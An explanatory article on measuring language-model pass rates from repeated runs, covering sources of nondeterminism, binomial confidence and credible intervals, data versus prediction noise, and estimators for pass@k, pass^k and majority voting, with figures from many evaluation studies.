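# Measuring how reliably a language model succeeds: repeated runs with Wilson, Jeffreys and bootstrap intervals

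## Pass rates, repeated runs and what an interval says

A language model is a program that generates text in response to an input, called a prompt. Developers and researchers usually judge models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for marking each output as a pass or a fail. A run is one marked output for one prompt. The same model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators want to know the pass rate, which is the probability that a run passes. They can't observe this probability directly, so they repeat the run, count the passes and calculate a range of pass rates that fit the count.

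Statisticians developed methods for this for surveys, medical trials and factory inspection, long before language models existed. AI evaluators have adopted them unevenly. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post, criticizes evaluation software for often treating models as deterministic functions, which would give the same output every time. It lists sampling, hardware, changing environments and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation.

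### How a model draws its output

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoder, the software that picks the next token, then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose share of that range contains the number. It adds the token to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text as input.

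Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before one is drawn. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use a toy example of a customer-support agent choosing among four next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

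| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The agent looks up the order in about 64% of runs at temperature 1 and in 87% at temperature 0.5. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the output, including which action the agent takes.

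A grader marks each output as pass or fail. Many differently worded outputs may pass, and the pass rate for a prompt is their combined probability. Temperature changes the probabilities of outputs, so it can change the pass rate as well as the scatter around it. A pass rate therefore describes a model at particular settings. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) put 5,760 questions about compass directions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Its average score was 0.55 under the default settings and 0.59 with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator.

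### Why outputs can differ at temperature 0

The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of 0 because it divides by the temperature. At that setting, software usually just picks the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. This method uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always give the same output, but in practice it often does not.

Rounding can change a language model's answer to the same question. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Inside a language model the discrepancies are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know"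 a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from there. The team ran four models under greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the differences in accuracy between set-ups.

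That explains why different machines give different results, but researchers disagree about why a single service's results can change from minute to minute. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads, whose scheduling can change the order of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) disputes this for ordinary text generation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives bit-for-bit identical results. It attributes the variation to batching instead. A server processes many users' requests together, and its low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on traffic, so a user's output can depend on how busy the server is.

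The company tested the idea by requesting 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation on that server. The routines are slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions. The problem has persisted, since *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account of it more than a year later.

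The hosting provider can also affect results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have performed differently at different providers. Differences in prompt templates, serving software or quantization (storing the parameters with fewer bits) could explain this. If a routing service sends successive requests to different providers, the runs may come from slightly different systems. Blackwell and colleagues ran a 100-question benchmark 90 times through Microsoft's interface to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90 times through OpenAI's own, with the same temperature and seed. The averages were 0.833 and 0.840. The gap is small, but if the two services were equivalent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. By contrast, a small Llama 3 model they ran on a single Mac gave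 the same answers every time once they fixed the seed.

Evaluators have to measure the variation between runs when they cannot remove it, and users of many current models cannot set the temperature to 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have turned reasoning off, and they cannot turn it off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that sending a temperature to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Agents' results also vary because agents may consult live websites or databases, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed does not keep a webpage from changing.

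### A run as a biased coin

In the simplest model of repeated runs, each run passes with the same probability p, and the result of one run doesn't affect any other. Under these two assumptions, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x passes in n runs is the number of ways to choose which x runs pass, multiplied by p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x).

If a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.8 is run 10 times, the probability of exactly eight passes is about 30%. Eight passes and two failures can occur in 45 orders, each with probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², and the total is 45 times that. The probability of any other number of passes can be calculated the same way.

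| Passes in 10 runs | Observed pass rate | Chance when the true rate is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.7% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 26.8% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 30.2% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 20.1% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 8.8% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.5 or lower | 3.3% |

A model with a true pass rate of 0.8 is most likely to pass eight of ten runs, but that happens less than a third of the time. About one evaluator in nine would see it pass all ten. Two models with this same true rate would get different counts in more than three-quarters of comparisons, and someone reading only the scores would rank one above the other.

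An evaluator has the reverse problem of estimating an unknown rate from a known count. If the model passes 8 out of 10 runs, the true rate could plausibly be 0.8, which produces that count 30% of the time, but it could also be 0.9 (19%) or 0.6 (12%). A rate of 0.3 would produce exactly 8 passes only about once in 700 sets of 10 runs, so the evaluator can largely rule it out. An interval separates the rates that fit the data reasonably well from those that do not.

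### Standard error, confidence intervals and coverage

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the whole experiment, so it measures how much the estimate would typically vary. For a pass rate p and n independent runs, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and 10 runs, this is 0.126, or almost 13 percentage points. With 40 runs it is 0.063, and with 1,000 runs 0.013. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many runs.

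The formula requires the true p, which the evaluator does not know. Evaluators usually substitute the observed rate, but this works badly when that rate is near 0 or 1. After 10 passes out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Better methods, such as the Wilson interval, give sensible ranges even for perfect scores.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure designed to capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. The share of repetitions in which it does so is the procedure's coverage. We can use the table of counts to work out the Wilson procedure's coverage by hand for 10 runs and a true pass rate of 0.8. The interval is 0.72 to 1.00 for 10 passes, 0.49 to 0.94 for 8, and 0.31 to 0.83 for 6. All of these contain 0.8, as do the intervals for 7 and 9 passes. The interval for 5 passes, 0.24 to 0.76,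 misses it, and the intervals for lower counts miss by more. The coverage is therefore the probability of getting 6 or more passes, which is 96.7%. Coverage differs at other pass rates and is sometimes below 95%, because the count can only be a whole number, which makes coverage change in jumps.

The 95% thus describes how often the procedure captures the true rate over many uses. It is not the probability that the true rate lies inside any one computed interval, because this framework treats the pass rate as fixed and the interval as varying. An evaluator who had already run the prompt many thousands of times, and so knew the rate to be very close to 0.8, might still get 5 passes in the next 10 runs and compute an interval of 0.24 to 0.76. The evaluator would know that this interval missed the true rate, even though the procedure was working correctly.

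People who want a probability for the rate itself need a Bayesian credible interval. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the pass rates that seem plausible before any runs, and updates it with the observed passes and failures. The result is the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of its probability. Given the prior, the rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Two evaluators with different priors can therefore get different intervals from the same 8 passes in 10 runs, although the gap usually narrows as runs accumulate. The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval based on a standard prior. Its coverage also tends to be close to 95%, so people use it as both a credible interval and a confidence interval.

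Contrary to a common belief, the next evaluation's score will fall inside a 95% confidence interval less than 95% of the time, because the repeat has random error of its own. Forecasting that score requires a wider range, called a prediction interval. Blackwell and colleagues chose prediction intervals for their benchmark scores because they cared about whether someone else could reproduce the result. When the repeat has as many runs as the original, their formula gives a range about 1.4 times as wide as the matching confidence interval. Neither kind of interval allows for grading errors, such as rejecting correct answers, and adding runs doesn't remove the bias they cause.

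### Which outputs and which prompts

A benchmark score averages over many prompts, so the choice of prompts adds a source of uncertainty that a single prompt's pass rate does not have. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which arises because the same model can answer the same questions differently when run again. Data noise arises because the benchmark's makers could have written or selected a different, equally good set of questions, some of which would have been harder or easier for the model.

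Data noise is easier to overlook than prediction noise, because rerunning a benchmark never reveals it. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Suppose each model gives the same answers on every run, so that prediction noise is zero. B is still not reliably better, because on another 100 questions of the same sort either score could easily shift by 5, and the order could reverse.

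Data noise, the variation due to the choice of questions, matters when a score is meant to measure more than performance on those questions. In Wang's example, a published driving-theory test contains the exact questions the candidate must know, so only the variation in answers counts. Most benchmarks, however, serve as samples of some wider ability. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's questions and accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. It finds wider intervals for the latter because they also account for the choice of questions.

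Task sets with similar average scores can differ in how much results vary between runs of the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST compared two sets on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%: "Penguins in a Table", which contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated runs of the penguin problems, but their performance varied more from one problem to another. Repeating the same questions would therefore help more with "Formal Fallacies". An evaluator who wanted to know how the models handle problems like the penguin ones in general would do better to write more of them.

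## How far a single run can mislead

Most published benchmark scores come from running each prompt once. Researchers can measure how much such a score depends on chance by repeating the whole evaluation with the same model, prompts and settings. Each repeat gives a total score, and the standard deviation of these totals estimates the standard error of a single score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an early example of this approach, a 2020 study that fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results.

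### Ten repeats of SWE-bench Verified

The largest of the repeat studies described here concerns coding agents, models that use tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub on which automated tests decide whether an agent's fix works. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds (the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results) and at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 attempts.

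Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in one scaffold, for example, fixed 21.4% of the issues in its worst repeat and 26.4% in its best. More repeats would probably have widened these ranges, so the standard deviation is a better guide to the error in one score. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-run scores for the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim progress from gains this small.

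Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation, which rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two. In one case, Qwen3-32B began two runs on an issue in Django, a web framework, with the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. One run searched a single file and put the patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and resolved the issue.

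### Larger swings

Some scoring systems magnify these differences. Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, rates contestants on a version of the Elo scale used in chess. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for five models on eight contests, with three repeats. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in the first repeat, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third, a spread of 349 points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 349 points above an opponent should win about 88% of the time. DeepSeek v3.1's average varied by 215 points, but Kimi K2's varied by only 29. The contests in the study's collection average about seven problems each, so a single problem can decide a rating. On one hard contest, DeepSeek solved one problem in one repeat and none in another, and its rating for that contest changed by 1,348 points.

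Results can also vary widely between runs when tasks build on each other. Web-Bench consists of 50 web projects, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, compared two Web-Bench evaluations of MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) had different first-attempt results. For GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) did.

The two evaluations were not quite identical, however, because in one a diagnostic tool gave the agent feedback after a failed first attempt. Yang and colleagues treat every change as noise, because the feedback comes too late to affect that attempt. But an agent that fails a task twice has to skip the rest of the project, so feedback that helps it complete a task on the second attempt also lets it try later ones. Some of the 113 changes may therefore be due to the feedback. The projects on which the tool was off give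 cleaner evidence, and the results on a few of them changed a great deal. On one, the agent completed half of the tasks in the first evaluation and none in the second.

Chance can also change which model scores higher. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested whether cheap models could grade proofs as human experts do. In the first repeat on 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' pass/fail decisions 87.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.0%. Over four repeats, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 88.1%. GPT-OSS-120B's first score was the highest of its four.

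With very few prompts, the score from one run is a poor estimate of a model's success rate. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash attempted five missions in each of five repeats. Its success rate averaged 54.2%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points.

### Evaluations that barely move

Other studies found little variation. *Jais 3* (2026) evaluated a family of six Arabic-centric models three times each and reports that almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks. A 100-question test on long documents had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, whereas ArabicMMLU, with roughly 14,000 questions, had one of 0.2 or less.

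Scores from current frontier models can vary just as little between runs. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models, including Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could locate objects in images from 1,400 written descriptions. When the models drew 2D boxes around the objects, no overall score had a standard deviation above 0.6 points across three repeats. Scores on the nine smaller datasets within the benchmark varied more, with standard deviations of up to 4.4 points. Even the small overall variation left second place uncertain, because Gemini 4 Argon scored 69.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.0%.

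Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks that involve controlling particle-physics software. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a separate pass or fail. Across the five repeats, the standard deviation of a model's mean score averaged only 0.0126. Partial credit helps to explain this, since an answer with one wrong value can fail and still keep most of its score. The number of passes varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.94 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points of the pass rate. The widest gap between a model's best and worst repeats was three tasks.

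When models' scores are far apart, variation of this size does not change their ranking. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), agents write physics simulations for graphics processors. Over three repeats, an agent using Claude Opus met one of the benchmark's speed thresholds on 64% to 66% of tasks, and an agent using a GPT model did so on 38% to 42%. Model rankings also stayed the same across three repeats in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, and across five in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026).

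An agent can even be consistent on individual tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It passed 44 of them at least once and failed the other six every time. Its average pass rate implies that only 2 of its 220 runs on those 44 tasks failed.

That consistency depends on both the model and the tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make existing programs faster, scores for GPT-6 Astra and another model, Hy4-Preview, had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points between repeats. Grading the same finished programs again gave different scores, and this inconsistency accounted for about a third of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's results, though three repeats are too few to estimate that share precisely.

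The same caution applies to most of these studies, which used between two and five repeats. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation calculated from three repeats runs from about half the calculated value to six times that value. In *EvoWeb* (2026), three GPT-5.6 models worked on 32 web applications, with three repeats. Their standard deviations were 0.007, 0.032 and 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally variable models would show a gap as large as that between the first and last about one time in twenty.

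### Stable totals and unstable prompts

The overall pass rate can stay the same between runs while the results for individual prompts change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted 278 computer-use tasks twice and passed 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time. Because the totals were equal, 24 must have gone from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

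Such changes tend to cancel because gains and losses are about equally likely. If D prompts change independently, the net change has a standard deviation of √D. For 48 changes that is about 7 tasks, or 2.5 points on a benchmark of 278, so a small net change is normal, though an exact tie was a little lucky. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent at temperature 0 ran the same 100 tasks twice. It gained nine tasks and lost six, so its score moved only from 88% to 91% despite 15 changes. Newer models show the same pattern. In *CatchBench* (2026), where a model must identify a step in the record of an agent's work, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.452 in both of two repeats but named a different step on 9 of 126 records.

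The number of prompts also limits how much a total score can vary between runs. One run of a prompt with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always passes or always fails and peaks at 1/4 when p is 0.5. If results on different prompts are independent, the variance of the average over N prompts is the sum of these variances divided by N², so the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5/√N. This limit is 22 percentage points for 5 prompts, 5 for 100, 2.2 for 500 and 0.4 for 14,000. The standard deviations on SWE-bench Verified are all below the 500-prompt limit, and Jais 3's on ArabicMMLU are below the 14,000-prompt limit.

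The limit no longer holds when results are linked, because they rise and fall together. In one of two evaluations, MiniMax M2.7 passed seven tasks from one Web-Bench project on the first attempt. In the other, it failed all seven and passed no new ones.

Two further studies counted how many prompts had mixed results, meaning at least one pass and one failure. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 on coding scenarios, and *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with simulation software on science questions.

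| Study | Model | Prompts × repeats | Total score | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 50 × 5 | Standard deviation 1.8 points | 4% |
| *ComponentBench* | GPT-5 mini | 278 × 2 | 52.5% both times | 17% |
| Singh and Vempati | Ten models | 28 × 5 | Standard deviation 3.4 points (average) | 17.5% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 × 5 | Standard deviation 0.9 on a 100-point index | 50% |
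| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* | GPT-5.1 | 200 × 4 | Standard deviation 4.1 points | 59% |

The last column depends partly on the number of repeats and the choice of model. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 gives mixed results in 18% of pairs of runs but in 41% of sets of five. *AgentLens* used GLM-5.1 because it was good enough to finish many scenarios and inconsistent enough to show variation. The 4.1 points for GPT-5.1 is slightly above the limit of 3.5 for 200 independent prompts. With so few repeats, the difference could be chance, or something may have shifted the results of a whole repeat together.

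The average can badly mislead someone who needs a task done every time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimization problems three times each. It solved an average of 29 per repeat, 47 at least once, and only 14 all three times. Among the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 at least once and just one every time.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. For DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found a single-run score of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. *SWE-agent* (2024) had already shown part of this pattern in six repeated runs with GPT-4. Each run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the issues at least once across the six runs.

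### When one run per prompt is enough

One run per prompt is enough to estimate an average when an evaluation has many prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts, run-to-run randomness gives one model's score a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and the difference between two models' scores a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points. That randomness could easily produce a 2-point lead but is very unlikely to produce a 10-point lead.

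A single run cannot show that a prompt passes every time. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 0.5 on each of 100 prompts, while another always passes 50 of them and always fails the rest. Both score about 50% on a single run, so that run can't distinguish them. A second run would, because about half of the first model's results would change and none of the second's would. The first model would pass any given prompt five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

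A list of the prompts a model passed in one run also makes the model look more dependable than it is, because it passed some of them by luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes this effect in 50 tasks that several agents had already attempted. Repeats tended to score lower where the recorded run had succeeded and higher where it had failed. The share of tasks whose scores varied ranged from 18% for an agent using GPT-Sol to 46% for one using Claude Sonnet. The 50 tasks came from a set of 87. In a separate evaluation, the Sonnet agent attempted each of the 87 five times, passing 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

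Long tasks may need repeated runs more than short ones. In *ARIA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested a car's infotainment system on six scenarios, five times each. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, but those with more than seven were less stable. This was mainly because some runs stopped with an error before reaching a verdict.

Repeating a prompt with the same wording also doesn't show how rephrasing it would affect the results. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) therefore measures stability across runs of the same prompt separately from stability when irrelevant details change.

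## Choosing what to estimate and collecting the runs

Before collecting runs, an evaluator must choose which prompts the result should describe and what counts as success when the model may attempt a prompt more than once. The same passes and failures can give a narrow or wide interval depending on these choices.

### One prompt, a fixed benchmark or new prompts

Sometimes the quantity to estimate is the pass rate of a single prompt. For example, a company that uses the same prompt every night to summarize its sales might want to know how often the summary is correct. Runs of other prompts provide little information about that rate.

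A developer with 200 regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything, might want to know whether the new version passes them as often as the old one did. The developer then needs to estimate the expected score on exactly these prompts, which is called the fixed-benchmark target. The only uncertainty comes from randomness between runs, so the developer can make the interval as narrow as they like by doing enough runs.

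A company choosing a model for customer support wants to know how the model will handle next month's requests, and the company's test prompts are only a sample of such requests. It is therefore estimating the new-prompt target. The uncertainty in this estimate comes from both the randomness between runs and the choice of test prompts, which is called data noise.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show the difference with simulated data in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They drew 20 prompts with pass rates anywhere between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each. The average score was 0.48. Its standard error was 0.020 as an estimate for those 20 prompts and 0.073 as an estimate for the population the prompts came from.

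The gap is just as large in real evaluations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 LeetCode programming problems. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with a 95% interval 4.1 percentage points wide for those 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind. The choice of target can therefore decide whether one model counts as better than another. NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions.

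The new-prompt target also requires a description of that population. Engineers who study software reliability use an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that users send. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent passes one task 20% of the time and another 80%, and three-quarters of requests are for the harder task. Its pass rate in use is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A benchmark that weighted the two tasks equally would give 0.5, and more runs would make the evaluator more confident in that wrong number. Evaluators can avoid this error by drawing test prompts from records of real use or weighting the prompts to match it.

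Few benchmarks are random samples. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent free LeetCode problems, later dropping one, and acknowledge that this amounts to a complete count of one period rather than a sample. They treat the new-prompt interval as an idealization and report the fixed-benchmark interval beside it, which is sensible whenever the population is poorly defined.

### Average pass rate, pass@k, pass^k and majority vote

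The average pass rate suits a product that runs the model once per request and uses whatever it returns. Products that work differently need other measures.

Pass@k (at least one pass in k runs) suits a system that can check several outputs and keep a good one. Code with automatic tests is the usual example. Pass^k (all k runs pass) suits work in which every attempt must succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which should treat the same request the same way every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. A majority-vote system runs the model several times and returns the most common answer, so it suits tasks with short answers that software can compare.

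Two models with the same average can differ widely on these measures. For example, model A might pass each prompt 90% of the time, while model B always passes nine prompts in ten and always fails the tenth.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@10 | Almost 1 | 0.90 |
| pass^10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Model A's pass^10 is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If software can recognize a good output and try again after a bad one, model A is the better choice. Model B is better for someone who needs the same prompts to work every day. Its failures are also easier to manage, as researchers at Princeton University pointed out in a 2026 *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*. When an agent always fails the same tasks, developers can find and deal with those tasks, but they can't do this for an agent that fails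 on different tasks each time.

The example also shows why pass@k and pass^k have to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Raising the overall average of 0.9 to the tenth power would give 0.35 for both models.

Majority voting can raise or lower the pass rate. With three independent runs, the vote counts as right when at least two pass. If a prompt's pass rate is 0.7, all three runs pass with probability 0.343 and exactly two pass with probability 0.441, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. If the pass rate is 0.4, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time. The 78.4% describes a system that runs the model three times per request, at about three times the cost, and is not a more accurate estimate of the single-run rate, which is still 70%. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* document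 (2026) to report how they combined the runs of each prompt.

The measures can differ widely for current models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
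| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If every task had the same 66.5% pass rate, Claude Opus 5 would have passed all 20 runs on about one task in 3,500. It actually passed all 20 on nearly half of the tasks, so most of its successes came from tasks that it almost never fails. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but that figure matters to a user only if something can pick out the successful attempt, which is hard for these tasks. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs made valid changes to the records and ended without an error.

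The choice of measure can also change whether a new version of a model looks better. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on the same benchmark. The average pass rate rose by between 3.9 and 14.5 points in the five business areas, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

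### Estimates from x passes in R runs

If a prompt passes x times in R runs, its estimated pass rate is x/R. The estimate of pass@k is the share of all k-run subsets of the R runs with at least one pass. This share is 1 − C(R − x, k)/C(R, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(x, k)/C(R, k), the share of subsets in which every run passes.

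With three passes in five runs and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs. One pair consists of the two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs consist of two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. For a majority vote of three, one of the ten possible sets of three runs has three passes and six have exactly two, so the estimate is 0.7. With x passes in R runs, the majority-vote estimate is [C(x, 3) + C(x, 2) × (R − x)]/C(R, 3).

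The counting formulas are unbiased, meaning that their estimates average to the true value. Putting the observed rate of 0.6 straight into the formulas for independent runs gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. This shortcut is biased because it lets the same run count twice, as though it were two separate attempts. On average, it makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high. For example, if the true pass rate is 0.6, the true pass^2 is 0.36, but the shortcut averages 0.41 over many sets of five runs.

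An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise, especially when k is close to R. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that passes 8 of 10 runs. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true pass rate is 0.8, however, that chance is 16.8%. With ten runs and k = 8, the estimate can take only four values.

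| Passes in 10 runs | Estimate of pass^8 | Chance when the true rate is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30.2% |
| 9 | 20% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 10.7% |

These values average 16.8%, but none is very close to it, and their standard deviation is 30 percentage points. Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance of the pass^k estimate. The variance is the sum, over r from 1 to k, of w_r × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), where w_r is the probability that two sets of k runs, each picked at random from the R runs, share exactly r runs. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. When k is close to R, any two sets share most of their runs, so averaging over the sets removes little of the noise.

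An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping k well below R and averaging over many prompts. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the pass rate when ranking models.

Finally, R must be the number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that use the number of test cases as R. A program that passes eight of its ten test cases is one run, and its results can't show what the model would write on a second attempt.

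### Keeping the system the same

All these formulas assume, as the binomial distribution does, that the pass rate is constant and the runs are independent. A model that produces the same output every time satisfies both assumptions, because its pass rate is 0 or 1. Most violations come from how evaluators collect the runs.

To keep the pass rate constant, evaluators should fix the model version, prompt, temperature, tools and scoring rule before the first run that counts. A general model name may not be enough to fix the version, since Blackwell and colleagues warn that some services can automatically update the model behind a name. If something changes partway through, the pass rate may jump, but the jump is informative only if the model attempted the same prompts before and after. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini with an output limit of 4,096 tokens on one half of their benchmark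 and 16,384 on the other. The halves contained different problems, so a difference in scores could have come from the limit or from the problems. They left o4-mini out of their pooled statistics.

It also helps to save the settings that the software actually sent. Zhou and colleagues' logs listed a top-p value for Claude models that never received one (top-p restricts the choice to the more probable tokens). They had to check the code to find out what each model had been sent.

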